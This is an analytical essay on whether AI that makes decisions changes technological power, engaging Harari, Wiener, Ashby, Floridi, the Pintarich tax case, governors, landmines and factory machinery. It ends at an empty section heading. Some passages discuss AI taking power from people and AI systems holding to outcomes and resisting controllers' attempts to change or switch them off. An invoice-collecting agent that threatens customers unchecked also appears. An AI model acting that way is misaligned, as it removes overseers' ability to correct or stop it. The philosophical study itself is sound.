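# Whether AI that decides in place of humans changes the nature of technological power

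## The claim that AI is the first tool that decides

Technological power is the ability that people gain, over nature and over one another, from the things they make. Much writing on the subject focuses on how much power a technology gives people. A crane lets one operator lift what a hundred labourers could not, and a printing press lets one author reach a million readers, but a person still decides what to lift and what to print. Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people need perception, judgment or language. It seems to many writers to break this pattern, because some AI systems choose the job applicant, the trade or the target themselves. If these writers are right, AI could change who holds power as well as how much of it there is.

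### Harari's wording

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. Gutenberg's press, for example, could copy Bibles but could not write a new commentary on one. Harari has repeated the argument in speeches and interviews since, and in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay about the book, he wrote, "AI isn't a tool—it is an agent."

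Most of Harari's other examples are weapons. In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he said that an atom bomb could not decide whom to bomb and that AI can. In October 2026 he extended the point to nuclear energy in general, telling a London audience that humans decide whether it produces cheap electricity or mass death, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). At the same event, he defined a tool as "something in our hands that empowers us".

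In his speech at Davos in January 2026, which Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes, Harari compared AI to a knife. A person holding a knife chooses whether to cut salad or commit murder, but AI, he said, is a knife that makes the choice itself. By July he was using a real example. In an interview with the Spanish newspaper *El País*, which Infobae reported, he contrasted a kitchen knife with an armed drone that can pick its own targets once it has AI on board.

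In the Davos speech, Harari also extended the claim from weapons to institutions. Many countries treat corporations as legal persons, which can own property and sue. New Zealand has done the same for rivers, and India for certain gods. Harari said this legal personhood had been a fiction until now, because executives, shareholders or trustees made the decisions in the name of the corporation or god. He argued that an AI system will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a company without people making its decisions.

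He has also described a weaker case, in which a person acts last. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian account of his 2026 interview with *The Economist*, quotes him as saying that people still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets. An army could require a person to fire every weapon and still let AI choose whom to kill.

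Part of Harari's claim is true by definition. If a tool is something that leaves decisions to its user, then nothing that decides is a tool, and "AI is not a tool" adds nothing to "AI decides". Harari would presumably reject the phrase "a tool that decides" for the same reason. The other part, that nothing before AI could make decisions, is a historical claim, and a single older device that made decisions would refute it.

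### An older contrast

The idea was in circulation about seventy years before *Nexus*. In 1953, the philosopher Hans Jonas wrote a critique of cybernetics, then a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. He contrasted the engines of the industrial age, which replaced human arms, with newer mechanisms that replaced perception and judgment.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, made a similar distinction seven years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted that machines might take control of mankind, and many people had dismissed the prediction. Wiener conceded that the machines of Butler's day were far less hazardous than those of 1960, because they "involved only power", while the newer machines also did some thinking and communicating.

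"Power" in that phrase has its engineering sense, the force that drives a machine, as distinct from control, which directs that force. Harari means political power. Wiener's contrast therefore does not by itself support a conclusion about politics. That would also require showing that a machine that takes over control changes who commands whom.

Wiener's main evidence came from machines that play checkers (draughts). The simplest kind scored each possible move by adding up numerical weights for such things as pieces won and the mobility of the pieces, then played the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviewed the record of earlier games, worked out which weights best matched the games won, and used those in later play. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer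 had fully effective control over them. Harari's example in the *El País* interview also came from a board game. AlphaGo, a Google system, beat the world champion at Go in 2016 with a style of play outside the known strategies.

Wiener worried about the speed of machines at least as much as their originality. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and then criticism comes too late to help. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt over unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to program the pushing of the button in a push-button war. Such a machine would have to train on war games, and if the rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, it might win on points at the cost of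 national survival. Sixty-four years before Harari's remark about the atom bomb, Wiener had already described a machine that decides when to use it.

If Wiener described these machines correctly, the change that Harari attributes to AI goes back at least to the checkers programs of the 1950s. This is consistent with Harari's claim, since a program that learns checkers is an early form of AI. But it means that anything new about the 2020s must be something else, perhaps the range and importance of the decisions that people now hand over.

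### The terms

People use several of the words in this debate loosely in everyday speech. A *tool* is something a person uses to do what they have chosen to do, as a waiter uses a corkscrew to open a bottle. *Amplification* means increasing the effect of a human action whose aim and timing a person has chosen. A megaphone, for example, carries a coach's shout across a field, but the coach chooses what to shout and when.

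A *decision* settles which of several possible outcomes will happen. A family that argues over three films and puts one on has made a decision. People disagree about whether deciding also requires understanding or intention. *Delegation* means giving another person, an organization or a machine the task of deciding, within limits set in advance. Parents delegate when they tell a babysitter "bed by nine, no sweets" and let her decide everything else about the evening.

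*Power over* people is the ability to settle what happens to them, even against their will. A landlord has it over a tenant who wants to stay when the lease runs out. The *controller* of a system is the person or organisation that can set, change or switch off its goals and rules. In an office with a locked thermostat, the controller is the building manager who has the key, no matter how many of the staff are cold.

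The sociologist Max Weber distinguished two things that are often both called "power". He defined *Macht* (power) as the chance of carrying out one's own will in a social relationship even against resistance, and *Herrschaft* (domination or authority) as the likelihood that particular people will obey a particular command. A thief who snatches a bag has *Macht* over its owner without needing anyone's obedience, while a general has *Herrschaft* only as long as soldiers carry out his orders.

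### The argument in steps

Harari's examples do not come as a formal argument, but they amount to something like this:

1. Earlier technologies left decisions to people.
2. AI systems make decisions.
3. Whoever or whatever settles outcomes for people holds power over them.
4. So AI moves power as well as enlarging it.

Steps 2 and 3 are enough to show that AI shifts power. Step 1 is meant to show that this shift is new. A mousetrap is already an awkward case for Step 1, since its owner chooses its aim but the mouse determines when it goes off. An older device that made decisions would weaken the claim that AI is unprecedented, but not the claim that AI shifts power.

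Step 2 depends on the phrase "by itself", which Harari uses repeatedly. It could mean that nobody approves the individual choice, as when a bank's software declines a card payment. It could also mean that nobody set the goal the choice serves, which is a much stronger claim. Both readings raise the disputed question of whether machines can decide at all in the sense that people do.

Step 3 is less obvious than it looks. A referee's coin settles which team kicks off, but nobody thinks the coin has power over the players. A babysitter decides much more, but the parents can phone and overrule her, so she has only as much power as they allow. Weber's definition of *Macht* (power) also requires the holder to have a will to carry out, and it is unclear whether an AI system has one. A broader definition of power, as the ability to settle what happens to other people, does not require a will.

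If an AI system, like the coin, settles outcomes without holding power, a person may hold that power instead, or perhaps nobody does. Step 4 does not specify who, if anyone, holds it, and people who accept the step may mean quite different things by it.

### Three readings of the conclusion

The armed drone from the *El País* interview could shift power in three ways. If it chooses its targets and its commanders cannot call it back, power has passed to the machine. If only a few states can build such drones, those states have gained power over the others. If a soldier in the drone's place would sometimes have held fire, using the drone removes a check on what commanders can order, even if nothing else has changed. All three could be true of the same drone, but each needs its own evidence.

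Harari often speaks as if power passes to AI systems. He told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that AI is the first technology that "can take power away from us", in a conversation summarised in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari*. The Nerve reported that he said in London that neither history nor evolution offers an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to Digital Watch, he also compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom King Vortigern of Britain invited to fight the Picts and the Scots, and who then stayed and took the country. Wiener used the comparison of a clever Greek slave who must often have dominated the actions of his less intelligent Roman master. The Roman wanted a slave who was both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought nobody could have both in full.

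Evidence for a transfer of this kind would have to come from conflicts between AI systems and their controllers, specifically whether systems hold to outcomes their controllers oppose and whether controllers fail when they try to change them or switch them off. AI systems owning things in their own name would also be evidence. According to Infobae, Harari himself noted that an AI system cannot currently have a bank account because it has no legal personality, though he pointed to a recent decision by Argentina's government to allow companies run by non-human entities. Loss of human control alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the machinery may gain nothing from it, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory whose owner loses control of production and then his money.

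Power may instead pass from some people to others through AI systems. Harari also describes this possibility. He warned Edwards that a few countries could monopolise the power of AI and dominate the rest, as the first industrial countries did in the nineteenth century with steam engines and telegraphs. At Davos he described AI systems as immigrants who would be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the story of Vortigern, whose mercenaries turned on him, because the AI systems described here would keep serving whoever sent them.

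The evidence for or against a shift in power between people is more familiar. Researchers would need to know who controls the important systems, how few controllers there are, and how closely the systems' decisions follow the controllers' interests. They could also compare how, for example, a bank and its borrowers or a delivery platform and its drivers fared before and after the organisation delegated a decision. None of this depends on whether a machine can decide in the full human sense, because power could shift between people even if AI were only an unusually good tool.

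Power may also stay with the same government or firm, which no longer has to work through people who might refuse, delay, leak or bend a rule. In Weber's terms, a ruler who gives orders to machines could keep his *Macht* and have less need of *Herrschaft*. Harari said at Davos that engineers can make weapons and soldiers can wield them, but an army requires somebody to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate. He was talking about the power of words, but strangers who need convincing can also refuse. *The Rise of AI Agents*, a summary of *Nexus*, describes a related change in information networks, which used to connect people with other people and with documents, and now also connect computers directly with each other. These direct links do not depend on a clerk who might object.

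To find out whether delegating decisions to AI has removed checks on power, one would count the people whose cooperation an action needs before and after the delegation, and look at how those people had behaved. Soldiers, clerks and tax collectors may have refused often enough to change what happened, but if they mostly complied, replacing them removes little restraint. The comparison should also include any new checks that machines make possible, such as a complete log of decisions for an auditor to read.

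## What counts as a machine making a decision

Harari's argument requires AI systems to make decisions, and whether they do depends heavily on what deciding means. Computer scientists call a program an "agent" if it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Philosophers usually require more, such as a mind or some moral responsibility. Facal (2026) describes a tension between the two uses in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium. Choosing one of these definitions largely settles whether machines make decisions before any machine has been examined. The remaining question is whether the argument about power depends on which definition is used.

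### The homing torpedo

One of the most permissive accounts dates from 1943. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of error and correction. The two men and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then proposed studying any object, living or not, purely through its inputs and outputs.

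In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else, as a hand does when it closes on a glass. A clock fails this test because it runs in an orderly way but never reaches a final condition. A gun also fails, because it fires just as well at random, whatever purpose its owner may have. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

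Unlike the gun, the torpedo uses negative feedback. As it runs, it receives signals from the target and corrects its steering according to the gap between its course and the target's position. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked such behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. They admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, but kept it because it let them describe animals and machines in the same terms, and they knew of no difference in kind that would rule this out.

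Hans Jonas attacked this account in his 1953 critique of cybernetics. He argued that a machine's goals are ours, so the torpedo serves its crew's purpose and has none of its own. Jonas traced purpose to need. An animal must keep finding food or die, so failure matters to the animal, whereas a torpedo is the same object whether it is running or stored in a rack.

Suppose a torpedo steers towards the loudest propeller in range. The enemy ship cuts its engines, and the torpedo circles back and sinks the submarine that fired it. Nothing went wrong on the behavioural account, because the torpedo reached the source of the noise. The result is a failure only in relation to what the crew wanted. This supports Jonas, because the error signal measures only the torpedo's distance from whatever its builders made it seek.

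Suppose there are two enemy ships and the torpedo sinks the louder one. The crew wanted a ship sunk but did not pick that ship. If deciding means settling which of several possible outcomes will happen, the torpedo decided, even if Jonas is right that it has no purpose of its own. Which ship it hit would matter far more to the sailors on both ships than whether it had a purpose.

### Agency with and without a mind

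Many people would say that this counts too much as deciding. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) replied to Harari's remark on an American television programme that AI is an agent. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, monitors and corrects its own conduct, and can reflect on itself. She argues that machines currently cannot do these things, so AI is an advanced tool. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that when people seem to lose agency to machines, they really lose it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

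The torpedo clearly fails this standard. Today's AI agents are a harder case. A coding agent can write a plan, run its program, read the error messages and change the plan. This looks like forethought and self-correction, but Margaryan could answer that the agent doesn't intend anything. More examples of the same behaviour would not settle whether it does.

As part of her case, Margaryan also recommends that AI remain firmly under human control. This advice, which no one gives about hammers, makes sense only if AI could slip out of human control. AI might do so without ever reflecting on itself.

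The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided the question of what goes on inside a machine by focusing on how people predict its behavior. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer has little hope of predicting its moves from the circuits, but can do fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that anything people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs in the only sense that matters.

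The stance is meant for things whose behavior it helps us predict. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that its weight does not. The torpedo is a similar case, because anyone with the wiring diagram can predict its behavior without mentioning desires. Talking about goals is much more useful for predicting the chess computer. Dennett's test therefore measures how useful it is to talk about a machine's goals. It does not show who gave the machine those goals or who can change them, and an argument about power has to account for both.

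Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, accepts that AI systems are agents but denies that they are intelligent. In 2004, he and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent is something that interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. These abilities don't require consciousness. Floridi now describes AI as separating successful agency from intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's presentation of one of his talks. He would rather ask what kind of agents these systems are than whether they really think.

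*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* rejects the claim that systems like ChatGPT have no intelligence, and also questions whether they are agents. It suggests calling something an agent only if matters can be "up to" it. That criterion is hard to apply when a bank's scoring system refuses a loan. The refusal is up to the system in the sense that no person looked at the application, but the system could not have answered differently, given the score and the cut-off.

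*The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (Carrigan, 2023) raises a more political objection. Floridi had been impressed that ChatGPT could learn and improve without being intelligent. Carrigan answered that ChatGPT does not direct its own improvement, since firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and steer it. Both could be right, because a system can be an agent in Floridi's thin sense even while a firm steers it.

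Wong (2025) complained that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) gives each system a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, and how well it can plan ahead and act for reasons. A credit-scoring system might rate low on planning and still affect thousands of people. This profile is an improvement on a yes-or-no test of agency, though someone still has to say which parts of it matter for power.

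### Prediction and judgment

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat a decision as a combination of prediction and judgment. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a borrower will repay. Judgment determines how good or bad each outcome would be. On their account, AI supplies the prediction and people supply the judgment, which would leave people in charge of what matters.

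A loan shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the borrower defaults, *G* the bank's gain if the borrower repays, and *L* its loss if the borrower does not. The bank gains on average by lending when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a bank gains $500 when a loan is repaid and loses $4,500 when the borrower defaults, it should lend whenever the risk of default is below 10 per cent. Suppose the managers also decide that turning away a good customer costs them $500 in lost goodwill. The cut-off then rises to about 18 per cent, and an applicant with a 15 per cent risk gets the loan. The managers' judgment has changed the decision, although the AI system's predictions are the same.

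The idea of dividing decisions between people and computers predates the economic work on it. Margaryan quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals and criteria while computers did the routine work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb add that separating the two parts of a decision can change who makes it. A branch manager once both estimated the risk and weighed it. If an AI system does the estimating, head office can set one cut-off for every branch, which moves power from one group of employees to another.

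The division holds less clearly for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose intermediate goals along the way. An agent told to collect a firm's overdue invoices might send polite reminders, offer discounts, threaten to stop deliveries, or report a customer to a credit agency. Choosing among these means weighing money against goodwill, and perhaps against the survival of a customer's business. The economists' account still works if the managers have ranked these outcomes in advance, but a manager who types a one-sentence instruction has ranked almost none of them.

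The agent has to fill the gap, and it may use patterns from its training about what people in the manager's position usually want. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb think machines can sometimes learn to predict a person's judgment from that person's earlier choices. But even if the agent correctly guesses what the manager would have preferred, the customer receives the threat before the manager has considered it. People set the final goal here, but they supply the rest of the judgment only where they thought to write it down or stop to check.

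### Amplified selection

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. This makes it harder to separate amplifying from deciding. He thought producing possibilities was easy. A child doodling for long enough would write down a correct equation, along with a huge number of wrong ones. The mathematician adds the ability to reject the wrong ones.

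Ashby rejected the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. He compared it to a medieval engineer's insistence that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. A stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory turning, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Selection can also happen in two stages, as when a gardener selects a sieve that then selects the stones from the soil, or a firm's directors appoint a personnel manager who selects the other staff.

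Ashby measured selection in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. In his example, a man chooses Green from the only two plumbers he knows, which takes one bit. That choice brings about a much larger selection when his secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which takes about 15.6 bits.

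Measured by how much each party selects, amplification and delegation have the same structure. A gardener using a sieve seems to be using a tool, and directors who employ a personnel manager are plainly delegating, but in both cases someone makes a small selection that brings about a bigger one. This measure leaves out discretion. A secretary who looks up a number in a directory selects more than her employer does, but she has no discretion because only one number is right.

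The same calculation works for a bank. Suppose a loan officer picks one of eight cut-offs for the risk of default, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A system then approves or rejects 10,000 applications. If approval and rejection are equally likely, and each decision is independent of the others, this takes 10,000 bits. If the system approves nine applications in ten, each decision takes about 0.47 bits and the total is about 4,700. In both cases, the system does far more selecting than the officer did.

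The extra selection comes from the applicants' records and the scoring formula, as the factory's extra power comes from coal. Once the records and formula are fixed, the officer's three bits select one of at most eight possible sets of 10,000 answers, one for each cut-off. The number of bits also doesn't measure how important a choice is. The officer's three bits may well matter more than all the rest, because moving the cut-off by one step might turn a thousand refusals into loans, while each of the system's answers affects one application.

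### Rules that nobody wrote

That makes the officer look like the real decision-maker, at least if somebody at the bank also chose the formula. But a formula can come from a record of past cases, as in Wiener's example of the draughts program that learned to beat its programmer. The programmer chose the goal of winning and the factors to consider, but nobody wrote the rule the program used to beat him.

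Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* uses a chess program to explain how a machine can surpass its programmer. A program that relies on the programmer's list of good moves can never play better than the programmer, but one that calculates more alternatives than a person could and records what worked can.

Wiener reported that opponents found the learning machines less rigid than the simpler ones, and that tricks that had once beaten a machine could stop working. But the machines could not add to the list of factors they considered, and they were clumsy in the endgame, mostly because they used the same strategy throughout. Wiener also warned that with this kind of programming, designers and operators lack an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

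A bank can build a credit-scoring system in much the same way, using past repayments to set the weights. The loan officer still picks one of eight outcomes for the 10,000 applicants, but she may be unable to say why any one applicant is approved or rejected. She has more control over how many people get loans than over which people get them.

Ashby wanted machines to do much more than play draughts. He had built the Homeostat, a device made of four connected boxes, each with a needle. If someone disturbed the connections, the device tried new settings until all four needles were stable at the centre again. Its roughly 300,000 combinations of settings came from a table of random numbers, and Ashby had not foreseen in detail which would work.

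Ashby proposed the same method for social and economic problems. People would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then search for a way of organising society that met these conditions and stayed stable. People would choose the ends, as the economists say they should. But a society that conscripted the unemployed and kept everyone else under curfew might meet all three conditions, and the instructions would not rule it out.

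### A letter that was not a decision

Courts cannot leave the meaning of "decision" open, because legal rights depend on it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the tax office had told Joseph Pintarich that he owed about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept $839,115.43. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid that amount on time, but the office later told him that he still owed more interest.

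If the letter recorded a decision to cancel most of the interest, the office had used its power and could not use it again. All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that nobody had decided to cancel anything. A decision of this kind, they said, requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much. The two judges took their test from an earlier refugee case and accepted that it might not fit every legal issue.

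Justice Kerr dissented because Celantano had the authority to decide, was doing his ordinary job, and had sent out something that anyone would take for a decision. He saw this as no different from dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake, and signing it without checking. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a decision by pointing to what they had been thinking. He added that the usual link between decisions and human mental processes may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

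Kerr observed that some Australian statutes already treat a computer's decision as the decision of a government agency. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a 2017 news article that listed 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. She reports that in October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear Pintarich's appeal, and she regards this as a missed opportunity to reconsider what a decision is.

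The computer in this case only merged some figures into a standard letter, and no one argued that it had weighed up Pintarich's request. People who insist that only minds decide usually want to keep human beings answerable for what machines do. But here, requiring a mind let the tax office go back on its own letter after Pintarich had borrowed money because of it. Kerr's approach would have held the office to the letter without claiming that the computer had a mind.

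### Four grades of decision

These cases are easier to compare with a scale that asks how much people have left open for the machine to settle.

| Grade | What people have fixed | What the machine settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing a rule | The action and what triggers it | Nothing that people left open | A timer that locks a door at six o'clock |
| Applying a rule to cases | The rule, or the method for learning it | Which people or things the rule picks out | A credit cut-off, a homing torpedo |
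| Choosing means | The goal | The steps towards it, including intermediate goals | The Homeostat, an AI agent collecting invoices |
| Choosing ends | At most a starting point | The goal itself | No agreed example |

The boundaries between applying a rule, choosing means and choosing ends are not sharp. A learned credit-scoring system applies a rule to each applicant, but it was choosing means during training, since the bank had set only the goal of predicting repayment. The difference between means and ends also depends on whose perspective is taken. Reporting a customer to a credit agency is a step towards getting paid for a firm with overdue invoices, but it may put the customer out of business.

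A machine that only executes a rule, such as a timer that locks a door, does not decide in a sense that matters for power, because whoever set the timer decided when the door would lock. Applying a rule to cases is enough for two of the three possible shifts in power. If head office sets the cut-off and a system applies it, the branch managers lose power to head office. If those managers used to make exceptions for people they knew, head office also loses a check on its power. Neither change requires the system to understand anything or have purposes of its own, so both would happen even if Jonas and Margaryan were right about machines.

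Power passes to the machine itself only if the machine does more than apply a rule. The clearest case would be a machine that chose its own ends and held to them when its controllers objected. A machine that chose only the means might also qualify, if it kept to them against its controllers' wishes and they could not stop it. A machine does not gain power just by being out of its controllers' control, as when a torpedo sinks the submarine that fired it.

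Harari's phrase "by itself" covers both the second grade and the fourth. His example of the atom bomb, which cannot decide whom to bomb, requires only the second, because a weapon that picked its victims by applying a rule would count as deciding whom to bomb. The claim that AI makes decisions is easy to defend at that grade, but the homing torpedo, which already made such decisions in 1943, counts against the claim that nothing did so before AI.

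## Whether earlier technologies only amplified human action

If AI is the first technology that makes decisions, people must have made the decisions with every earlier one. The homing torpedo of 1943 is a counterexample, but Harari could treat one guided weapon as an early relative of AI. He could also appeal to the amplifier view, a general account of technology which holds that tools only amplify what people do. Its best-known defenders were writing about hooks, railways and village computers, and had no stake in the argument about AI.

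### Tools as extensions of people

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that people model their tools on their own bodies, mostly without noticing. He called this organ projection. A hook copies a bent finger, a bowl copies a cupped hand, and telegraph wires spread through a country as nerves do through a body. In *Understanding Media: The Extensions of Man* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued that the wheel extends the foot, clothing the skin, and electric media the nervous system. On both accounts, a tool extends or strengthens something people already do.

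McLuhan supports only part of the amplifier view. He thought railways changed the size of cities and the pattern of work whatever the trains carried, and he ridiculed the idea that technologies are good or bad only according to how people use them. In his view, the railway extended the human foot but also had effects that none of its users had chosen.

The most careful modern version of this view is in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, where the computer scientist Toyama (2011) tried to explain why bringing computers to poor communities so often disappoints. He argued that technology multiplies people's intentions and abilities but cannot replace them where they are missing. Suppose one school teaches ten units of arithmetic a year and another teaches two. If computers added three units to each, the schools would teach thirteen and five, and the gap would stay at eight.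 If computers multiplied the teaching by one and a half, the schools would teach fifteen and three, and the gap would grow to twelve. Technology also amplifies bad intentions, so a corrupt official does more damage with a computer than without one.

Toyama drew on studies by Mark Warschauer, who found that computers helped well-run schools with strong teachers but had no effect or did harm in schools struggling with the basics. The harm doesn't quite fit the idea of technology as a simple multiplier, since multiplying a small positive number never makes it negative. Presumably the computers also took up money and teaching time in those schools.

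Toyama argued that even universal access would not close the gap, because people differ in what they can do with a machine and in what they want from it. He imagined giving an academic and a poor farmer from a remote village the same internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The academic would raise far more, and the difference could not be due to the computer, because both had the same one. He applied the same reasoning to the American debate about guns, agreeing with the gun lobby that violence requires someone who intends it and with its opponents that a gun makes that person more dangerous.

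This evidence concerns who benefits from a technology and does not show that people make every choice along the way. A system that picked a bank's borrowers without human help could still make a rich bank richer, as Toyama would predict. The amplifier view therefore combines the claim that a technology's effects depend on people's aims and abilities with the claim that people make all the decisions. Harari's contrast depends on the second claim, which could be false even if the first is true.

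### Devices that run unattended

In 1788 James Watt adapted a device already in use on windmills to control the speed of a steam engine. Mill owners wanted a steady speed, but the load on an engine changed whenever workers connected or disconnected a machine. An attendant could stand at the steam valve and adjust it by hand. The governor did the attendant's job as follows:

1. The engine turns an upright spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms.
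2. When the load falls, the engine speeds up, and the balls swing outwards and upwards.
3. The rising arms move a sleeve on the spindle, and a lever attached to the sleeve partly closes the steam valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, which slows down. The balls sink and the valve opens again.

Ignoring friction and the weight of the sleeve, the balls hang below the pivot of the arms by a vertical distance

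*h* = *g* / *ω*²,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute, *h* is about 25 centimetres. At 66 turns it is about 20.5, so the balls rise by more than 4 centimetres, which is plenty to move a lever. Each speed gives one height, and each height gives one position of the valve. Whoever built the linkage had settled in advance what the governor would do at every speed.

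Nobody chose the moment at which a steam engine's governor cut the steam, even though the governor looks like a mere extension of its owner. If amplification requires a person to choose both the aim and the timing of an action, the governor did something other than amplify. The household thermostat is similar. In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman uses it as an example of acting without thinking, noting that it turns on the heating with no knowledge of what it is doing or why.

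Landmines are hard to reconcile with the amplifier view, even if its defenders drop the requirement about timing and ask only that a device serve someone's aim. The mill owner wanted a steady speed and the householder wanted a warm room, and their devices served those aims. But once a soldier has buried a mine, armed it and left, it explodes when enough weight presses on its plate, whether the weight is that of an enemy soldier or of a child collecting firewood twenty years after the war. By then the soldier may be dead, or may badly want the mine gone. The mine still determines which of the people who cross the field will die, and it may serve no living person's aim.

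The defender can answer that the mine carries out an old aim, to kill whoever steps there. This is true, but it stretches amplification to cover anything a person once set going, including an AI agent launched last week. Neither the narrow definition nor this broad one separates AI from all the older devices, because the governor and the landmine already did more than amplify under the narrow definition, and AI also amplifies under the broad one.

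Unlike the atom bomb in Harari's example, a mine does select its victims, but very crudely. It explodes in response to a single quantity, such as pressure, so either a soldier or a cow can set it off.

### The factory and its workers

LIRNEasia's *Can telecenters and OLPC end poverty* (2010) quoted an article in which Toyama listed computers, guns, factories and democracy as powerful tools and said that human forces ultimately determine their use. The factory fits this list poorly. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that a craftsman uses a tool, but that in the factory the machine uses the worker. A woman at a spinning wheel could stop when her back hurt, while a worker at a steam-driven spinning machine had to keep up with the engine, whose speed a mechanical governor might hold steady.

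The same engine could amplify the mill owner's power and set the worker's pace, much as a supervisor would. This is compatible with Toyama's thesis, since the owner chose the speed and gained from it. But the phrase "people decide how to use technology" can mislead, because the workers who had to keep pace weren't the people who decided.

In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. He wanted to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised a union. Winner (1980) reports in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that unskilled workers on the new machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process had. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone. The machines amplified his power over his workers despite making worse castings.

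Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, thought that factory machinery imposed authority no matter who owned it. In "On Authority", an 1872 essay against the anarchists, he asked readers to imagine that a revolution had already given workers ownership of the cotton mills. Cotton would still have to pass through several operations in order, and everyone would still have to arrive on time for hours fixed by the steam engine. The automatic machinery of a big factory, he wrote, is "much more despotic than the small capitalists who employ workers ever have been". He argued that railways and ships at sea required the same obedience.

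Engels thought that factory machinery would require even new owners to keep the old timetable. Winner points out that this conflicts with *Capital*, where Marx thought that modern machinery removed the technical need to tie each worker to one small task for life, and that capitalism kept the practice anyway. If Marx was right, new owners could organise the same machines very differently.

Engels accepted that the workers might settle questions about the mill by majority vote. On his account, the machinery required everybody to follow a decision once someone had made it, but it did not determine who made the decision, and it left much of the content open. So even if Engels was right, the steam engine constrained what people could decide without deciding for them, as a mountain range constrains where people can build a road.

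Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular social arrangement from those that are more compatible with one. He considered the atom bomb a clear case of the first kind, because nobody can safely keep one without a strict chain of command. He left the matter open for railways and refineries. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that such systems needed hierarchies of professional managers, but other writers cited car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence against this.

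The atomic bomb fits Harari's contrast poorly, even though it can't choose a target. If Winner is right, acquiring one changes who must obey whom, even in a country that wanted only a deterrent. That change in power comes neither from amplifying human action nor from a machine making a decision.

### Doors and bridges

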